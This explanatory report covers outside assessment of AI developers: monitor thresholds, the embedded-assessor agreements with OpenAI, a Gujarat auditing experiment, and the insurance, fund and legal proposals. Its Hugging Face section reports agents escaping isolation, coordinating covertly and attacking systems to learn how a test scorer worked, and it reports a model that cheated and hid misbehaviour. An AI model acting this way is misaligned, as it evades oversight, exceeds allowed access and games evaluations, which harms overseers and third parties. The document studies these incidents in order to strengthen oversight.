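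Whoever runs a monitor has to choose how suspicious a record must look before it triggers an alert. OpenAI makes that choice for its own monitors, and cost is one factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents carry out 100,000 tasks in a day and misbehave in 100 of them. At a sensitive setting, the monitor flags 95 of the 100, along with 2,000 harmless tasks. At a less sensitive setting, it flags 70 of the 100, along with 200 harmless tasks. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the first setting takes about 175 staff hours a day and the second about 22. The less sensitive setting saves the developer roughly 150 hours a day but misses 30 cases instead of five, and some of the resulting harm may fall on other people.

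A monitor's alerts don't include the cases it missed, but one way to estimate their number is to have outsiders search the same records independently. Suppose the monitor flagged 80 real cases of misbehaviour, and the outsiders found 50, of which the monitor had flagged 40. This suggests that the monitor caught about 80% of all cases. The total would then be about 100, so the monitor missed about 20, of which the outsiders found ten. The estimate is too low if some misbehaviour is hard for both the monitor and the outsiders to see, and it fails if the developer hands over only some of the records.

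*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. By November, OpenAI had also worked with METR to stress-test OpenAI's monitors, according to an announcement that thezvi quotes.

In June, METR (2026) gave an encouraging view of OpenAI's monitoring. It had learned, partly from incidents OpenAI shared with it, that the model GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR reasoned that a company that catches and reports such faults would probably also notice worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking. It partly credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use and its practice of not training models against their chain of thought, since such training could lead them to hide their intentions.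 But the faults OpenAI had caught were fairly overt, so they are weaker evidence that it can catch subtle ones. METR could also learn of an internal incident only if OpenAI noticed and reported it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says that an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

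Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Whatever the monitors recorded, staff did not recognise the attack in time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* attributes recent incidents of this kind to weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment.

OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. Mother Jones reports that they had only two days on site at first, and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR's staff had no fee at stake, but OpenAI controlled how long the investigators could stay and what they could examine.

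METR's report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account, and described how the agents had organised themselves. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

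The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to read themselves. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 73 eight-hour days, and three people working for six days have only 18 between them. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This casts more doubt on the findings about why the agents under investigation acted as they did than on the count of messages, which is easier to check.

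OpenAI didn't prevent the publication of a report that embarrassed it. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than if nobody outside the company had known. There may be many incidents that outsiders don't know about. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that state attorney general Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet.

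### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. All three had been closely involved in the METR and Redwood investigation.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. The newspaper's sources said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

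The researchers believe that OpenAI dismissed them for their safety advocacy and that the reasons it gave were a pretext. All three had recently spoken out. Wang and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had said that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

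These accounts are partly compatible. The three may have broken a real rule, and OpenAI may have punished them more severely because of who they were. Comparing their treatment with that of other employees who had shared similar information with outsiders could help settle the question, but only OpenAI has those records. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the further misconduct was, possibly for legal reasons, and its silence doesn't prove the charge false.

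The three wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations.

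Even if the dismissals were fair, they could affect outside assessments. Assessors can't ask for a log they don't know exists, and they often learn about logs from employees. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an assessor have more reason to keep quiet after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs over information that went outside the company.

### The agreements of 16 November

About six weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI named the first outsiders who would work inside the company for longer than a few days. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations, each with a different task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three test AI models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

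Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests can't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Assessing the last claim will partly test OpenAI's monitors.

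METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of the monitors but haven't settled what it will cover.

Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models for deception, manipulation and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any party's terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a few models, including at least one internal-only model, and to unedited chains of thought, selected tests and many past transcripts.

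Goodfire will use its own software to watch training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI and each assessor agreed on what the assessor would examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Checking those claims can miss problems that the company never made a claim about. OpenAI says the new access will also help assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", but thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The published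 terms themselves are evidence that some topics go unmeasured, although they cover only a first phase.

### What the assessors can publish

Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one set of training tasks rewarded a model for hiding its errors. Apollo can report those tasks if it finds them in the records it has. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to attest to them. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

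This rule is defensible, since the engineer might be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it lets the company under examination keep an unconfirmed allegation out of a report even when the allegation is true.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Both assessors may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This makes it much harder for OpenAI to present a heavily restricted assessment as complete. However, readers still can't tell what was removed or why, as with Anthropic's redactions of METR's work.

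Under the agreement, Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a serious fault in a similar model, it couldn't publish the finding, but it would report the fault, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee could make OpenAI act on a finding that outsiders never see, so the restriction affects public knowledge more than it affects safety inside the company.

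After Sam Altman's September pledge, a group of researchers, mostly at the research organisation GovAI, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends terms for arrangements of this kind. Apollo's and Transluce's arrangements come close to its recommendations on redaction but fall well short of them on length and access.

| | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends | Apollo Research | Transluce |
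|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended in early 2027 |
| Extra access | The developer grants requests unless it has a specific reason, which it shares | OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property | OpenAI decides; Transluce publishes what it asked for and the answers |
| Staff | Same access as employees doing similar work | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
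| Redaction | Narrow, and never just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Reports | Detailed, at least every quarter | Two | One, with no results on internal-only models |

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. OpenAI linked the November agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and thezvi notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge.

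Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees can't report problems in confidence through Apollo.

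The three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge, and say the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary, given what Altman had promised, and he said nobody had a good answer. All three have a dispute with the company, but Balesni saw these negotiations from the inside, and the published terms support his description. Mother Jones, which made similar criticisms, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

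OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and have a way to obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

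Some of the limits have a sound basis. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that evaluators working on site are likely to come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and that developers worry about legal trouble if an assessor uncovers wrongdoing. California's lawsuit makes the legal worry more pressing for OpenAI. The paper suggests vetting evaluators, supervising them, limiting what they can take off site and imposing cooling-off periods (for example, a wait before joining a competitor). OpenAI already vets Transluce's staff, supplies their devices and has rules on cooling-off periods. These protections make security a weaker reason to limit which employees an assessor may talk to.

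OpenAI could still meet the pledge, and Transluce's planned follow-up would be a step towards it. thezvi considers the four assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but insists that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's promise.

### Ties that remain without a fee

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the two sides haven't settled the details, and OpenAI may have read the first report by the time they do. Transluce is in a similar position to an auditor who hopes to sell a client more work, except that it would gain access instead of money.

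METR depends on developers in the same way. It has disclosed that it uses AI products for free and has close personal ties to developers' staff. Its most important work also requires the developers' permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored those models. METR first wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

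METR has criticised developers despite this dependence, both in its Hugging Face report and in its review of Anthropic's August risk report. David Sacks has complained about METR's links to Anthropic. If those links did bias METR, they might make it too harsh on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, as easily as too lenient on Anthropic.

Apollo Research and OpenAI have jointly tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, and have studied how models behave when they know that someone is watching. Apollo therefore knows the subject well, but it may be reluctant to find serious faults in methods it helped to test. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) also describes an Apollo team that builds monitors for coding agents. If Apollo sells those monitors, it could instead gain from reporting that a developer's own monitors are inadequate.

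Goodfire has the clearest commercial ties. Anthropic owns a stake in it, and thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. That suggests its owners aren't simply trying to please OpenAI, but Goodfire isn't a disinterested judge of OpenAI, its partner and onetime potential buyer, or of Anthropic, its shareholder. To thezvi, Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That work may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat its findings as an independent assessment.

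No findings from the four pilots are public yet. Transluce's six weeks run until about mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months until at least mid-March. Transluce's report should list what Transluce asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI refused. That list would be the first public record of how OpenAI uses its control over an embedded assessor's access.

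## Who should choose and pay the auditor: an experiment in India and the proposals for AI

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the outsiders who evaluate them, much as bond issuers choose their rating agencies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when audited companies lose that choice. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change who picked factories' auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. They knew of no earlier reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

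### How Gujarat's old audits worked

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat set up yearly audits for highly polluting factories because government inspections seemed to have failed. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

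The system had several safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while factories paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.

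### The reform and its results

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, from a research network that runs randomised trials, 233 of them entered the new system by lottery and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
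- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

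The colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system and found the auditors' reports unreliable. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

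The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system than in the old one. The improvement therefore can't be due to better firms joining the new system. The reform gave firms that could already report accurately a reason to do so.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that their average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants in the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. The fall was clear for water pollution but too small to distinguish from chance for air pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and limiting their influence lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

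The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. Plants slightly over a limit received a closure warning or had their power cut less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for plants more than ten times over it. Accurate reports changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. An accurate report on an AI model may similarly change little if nobody can make the developer respond.

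### What the experiment cannot separate

The reforms were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Auditors in the new system began reporting markedly more pollution just as the accuracy bonus started, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. But this compares one year with the next, so something else may also have changed.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. Checks would do little if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

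A rough calculation shows how an auditor's fee affects whether checks deter false reports. Suppose a factory offers an auditor 10,000 rupees for a false report, and there is a 20% chance that someone will repeat the readings. If being caught would mean losing its certificate, the auditor has a financial reason to refuse only if the future profits it would lose exceed 50,000 rupees (10,000/0.2). An auditor that makes 5,000 rupees on each audit would have to expect more than ten future audits, and one that makes no profit would have no financial reason to refuse.

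The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for AI proposals that copy only one of its features, such as central payment. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the auditors' readings might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor regulators have any say in who audits a plant.

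### Why an AI safety judgement is harder to recheck

The engineering colleges could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI results are at least as easy to recheck, because an evaluator can test an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. If one evaluator reports that a model complied with 12 of 200 dangerous requests, another can send the same requests to the same version and should get a similar number.

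But the most important conclusions are often judgements, such as that a model has no hidden dangerous skill or that its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Two competent evaluators may disagree because one searched harder or used a different method, and there is no legal limit to settle who is right. Paying evaluators to agree with a recheck could even be harmful, because one who found a new danger that the checker missed would lose money. The safest choice for an evaluator would then be to run only the usual tests.

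One alternative is to test the evaluators on cases where the answer is known. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which they are, as some testing schemes for forensic laboratories do. For AI, a checker could train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether the evaluator finds the fault. This would measure skill and honesty together, but only for the kinds of fault the checker thought to plant.

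### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers' business

The best-known proposal for AI gives developers more freedom to choose their auditor than Gujarat's reform gave factories. The government would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether developers meet them. In the version Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", developers must buy oversight from one of these bodies. Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, has turned his idea into model legislation.

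Ball's plan would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Victims couldn't sue the developer if a criminal used a certified model to defraud them, but they could still sue if the model escaped from the developer's own tests and defrauded them by itself. Ball points out that phone companies aren't liable for fraud that customers commit by phone, and he worries that judges and juries without expertise would otherwise write the first safety standards for AI.

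Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their methods faster. Ball wants several of them so that different approaches can compete. The builder would still pick the tester, though Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the two would be separate from each other and from the body that sets the standard.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that a verifier has a financial reason to be lenient if developers select and pay it. Suppose one verifier demands six weeks of testing and another grants the same legal protection after two weeks. Developers will tend to choose the second, and the first will have to relax its demands or lose business. Credit ratings became less informative in much the same way as Fitch took business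 from its older rivals. Legal protection would make the problem worse, as regulators' reliance on ratings did for credit ratings.

Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and would have the government authorise and oversee the verifiers. To catch a lenient verifier, though, officials would need to recheck its work, which takes the expertise they supposedly lack. *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Ball has cited FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, as a successful example. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so they can't leave for a more lenient rival.

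### Evaluators whom the developer pays but doesn't choose

A smaller change would have the developer pay for its evaluation but let a regulator choose the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. American drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their products, but they don't choose the reviewers. *Key Institutional Considerations* uses both as models for AI and argues that developers should pay because they create the risk and profit from the product.

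This would end rating shopping, but an evaluator might still hope to sell the developer something else. *Key Institutional Considerations* therefore proposes barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. The regulator also needs to know enough to choose well, and the developer still controls access to its models and staff. The paper proposes an arbitrator with binding powers to settle disputes over access. It would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't obtain a pass by withholding records.

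### A pooled fund

Gujarat's auditors drew their fees from a common pool, so they didn't depend on any one factory for payment. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Leading developers would each contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. A non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different company after a set period.

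The fund's main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. A developer that disliked a report could stop paying, and evaluators that depended on the fund would know this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start the fund, so developers could also influence which organisations and methods qualify. Voluntary funding can be made partly secure. Meta put $130 million that it can't take back into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

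*Key Institutional Considerations* would make payment compulsory by law. Its model is the body that oversees American auditors, which collects fees from public companies and can take legal action against those that don't pay. A separately governed administrator would assign evaluators to developers and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

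The plan also includes something like Gujarat's rechecks. An oversight body would review randomly selected evaluations, and the fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block these repeat tests. But a committee would choose evaluators by expertise, with rotation or competition among those who qualify, because a random draw could send a specialist in classroom software to test a model's hacking skills. This gives up some of the lottery's protection against influence, since a developer could try to win favour with every qualified organisation if there were only three.

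The people who wrote the proposal work at organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could benefit from guaranteed funding. They acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan don't yet exist. Having one administrator make every assignment would also give developers and politicians a single organisation to lobby, although the plan would exclude companies and evaluators from governing it.

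### Compulsory insurance

An insurer has a reason to assess risk accurately because it has to pay for the damage if it overlooks a fault, whereas an inspector may still collect a fee. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this association as the beginning of the first TÜV, one of Germany's inspection organisations.

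AI Frontiers' essay proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would pay the insurer, as it would pay an IVO, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would risk its own capital. The insurer might test the developer's models itself or hire evaluators to do so. A post by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that insurers can have more reason than their customers to invest in safety. For example, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gains nothing from the neighbours' lower risk, but an insurer that covers the whole street does benefit from it.

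This works best when losses are frequent enough to show which insurers have priced the risk correctly. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses, each with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a fire that costs $1 million. It should expect about 100 fires a year, costing $100 million. If the fires are independent, there will usually be between about 80 and 120, so $130 million would cover the claims in almost every year. After a few years, the insurer would know if its estimate was badly wrong.

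Now suppose the insurer sells one AI developer $10 billion of cover against a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is again $100 million a year, but the insurer needs access to the full $10 billion. If keeping that capital available costs 5% a year, that comes to $500 million, five times the expected loss. As with evaluators, years without a disaster would provide little evidence of whether the insurer had judged the risk correctly. A careless insurer could undercut a careful one for a decade and look more efficient, so developers could shop for cheap cover much as they might shop for a lenient verifier.

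AI losses may not be independent either, because a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that insurers can't tell which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. The cyberattack insurance market took about 20 years to mature without solving a similar problem. An insurer that can't assess the risk may simply charge more, which doesn't make anyone safer.

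Several proposals would move the largest losses to someone with more money. CSIS suggests that the US government cover catastrophic losses that hit many companies at once. Trout (2024) proposes leaving insurers out of this part of the market and requiring developers of models above a certain size to pay the government directly, according to the danger they pose. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high return but can lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

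These arrangements make insurance more affordable but can weaken the incentive that justified it. If an insurer pays only the first $1 billion, it has little reason to investigate whether a disaster would cost $5 billion or $50 billion. The government or the bondholders would have to investigate that instead. None of this works for a disaster so large that nobody is left to pay, and Trout accepts that governments couldn't cover an existential catastrophe.

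Some people who argue for AI insurance could profit from it. An employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) and states that the company did not fund the research.

### Public auditors and outsiders

A government could instead do the audits itself. Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drew on nine auditing regimes in other industries to ask who should examine advanced AI. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need inside access to a model. They would leave most governance and security audits to private firms under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

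Qualified evaluators are already scarce, so hiring them would be difficult. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that government bodies also face salary caps, funding restrictions and political shifts. If a developer offers several times a public salary, officials have a reason to leave, and perhaps to avoid offending a future employer. Koivula and Tlaie see the same danger for private evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have assessed.

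A developer can't dismiss a public auditor, but politicians can replace its head or cut its budget. They may want mild findings about a national champion, or harsh ones about a company that has criticised them. Fees set by law and pay rules separate from the civil service would reduce these problems but not remove them. Gujarat's history is also a warning about relying on public auditors, because its High Court turned to private ones after public inspections proved disappointing.

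*Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) considers auditors hired by neither the developer nor the government, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups. Drawing on audits in finance, health and environmental protection, it argues that these outsiders need support from other institutions. Incident reports would help them decide what to investigate, the law would secure their access, and an oversight board would accredit them. Because these outsiders have no contract to lose, they can choose topics that a developer would avoid. But they need funding, and a developer has good reason not to give a large and changing group of people access to an unreleased model. They may therefore be most useful for checking products already on sale.

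The table compares the proposals with Gujarat's reform.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | Gujarat feature it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reform | A lottery | A central fund | The regulator, by withdrawing certification | – |
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer | The developer, by switching; the government, by withdrawing the licence | None; closest to the old system |
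| Evaluator appointed by a regulator | The regulator | The developer being evaluated | The regulator | The audited company doesn't choose |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Developers and donors, through the fund | The fund | Central payment; the company doesn't choose |
| Compulsory pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Developers, through fees set by law | The administrator, or the body that licenses evaluators | Central payment; the company doesn't choose; rechecks |
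| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through premiums | The insurer; the developer, by changing insurer | A financial reward for accuracy |
| Public auditor | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The government | The company neither chooses nor pays directly |
| Accredited outsiders | The outsiders themselves | Grants or their own employers | The oversight board, by withdrawing accreditation | The company neither chooses nor pays; independent rechecks |

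## Laws and standards on auditor independence in AI

American lawmakers have begun regulating AI auditors, but the laws passed so far let developers choose and pay their own auditor. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California has passed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require two kinds of review. As of December 2026, none of these measures yet imposed a duty on developers.

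### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

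Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, it must also hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework requirements.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois requires that the auditor be competent, that neither the auditor nor the developer have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's pay not depend on the results. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A summary could mention "two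 deviations from the framework" without making clear how serious they were.

The penalties in Illinois's frontier AI law are small for the companies it covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

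While the bill was in committee, one critic said he saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added amendments on who may carry out audits and what an audit should include. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Anthropic was among those whose recommendations and requests shaped the amendments, along with the state's emergency management agency, a group called Secure AI and Senate Republicans. A company the law will cover therefore had some influence over the rules for its own auditors. CNHI doesn't specify which changes Anthropic asked for, and those changes may have made the rules stricter. The same amendments delayed the law's effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. The state House passed the final bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

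TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing, unlike accounting, mostly lacks them. Vague standards make a conflict of interest more dangerous, because an auditor who wants to please a client can choose a lenient method and still claim to have followed accepted practice.

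### Checking a company's plan and testing its models

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit Illinois requires as a check that a company's processes for managing risk work as intended, which is different from testing a model.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model on 100 questions about biological weapons, and to add stronger safeguards to any model that answers more than half correctly. A new model gets 35 right, so the developer releases it without the stronger safeguards. A compliance auditor would pass the developer if it ran the test, recorded the score honestly and followed its own rule. An outside evaluator who tested the model itself, with better software and more attempts, might find that it could answer 70 of the questions. The developer would then have kept its promise but released a dangerous model without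 the stronger safeguards.

In September 2026 some evaluators said that no law required third-party evaluation, although Illinois had enacted its audit requirement two months earlier. They were right at the time, since the Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028. They may still be right after it starts if "evaluation" means testing models. SB 315 requires developers to report how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing a model, but a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it involved none. California and New York likewise require developers only to describe their use of third parties.

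Compliance audits can find things that model tests miss. For example, an auditor could discover that a developer skipped a promised safety review because a launch was late, which testing the model would not show. None of the four assessors OpenAI named in November will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which a yearly compliance audit would do.

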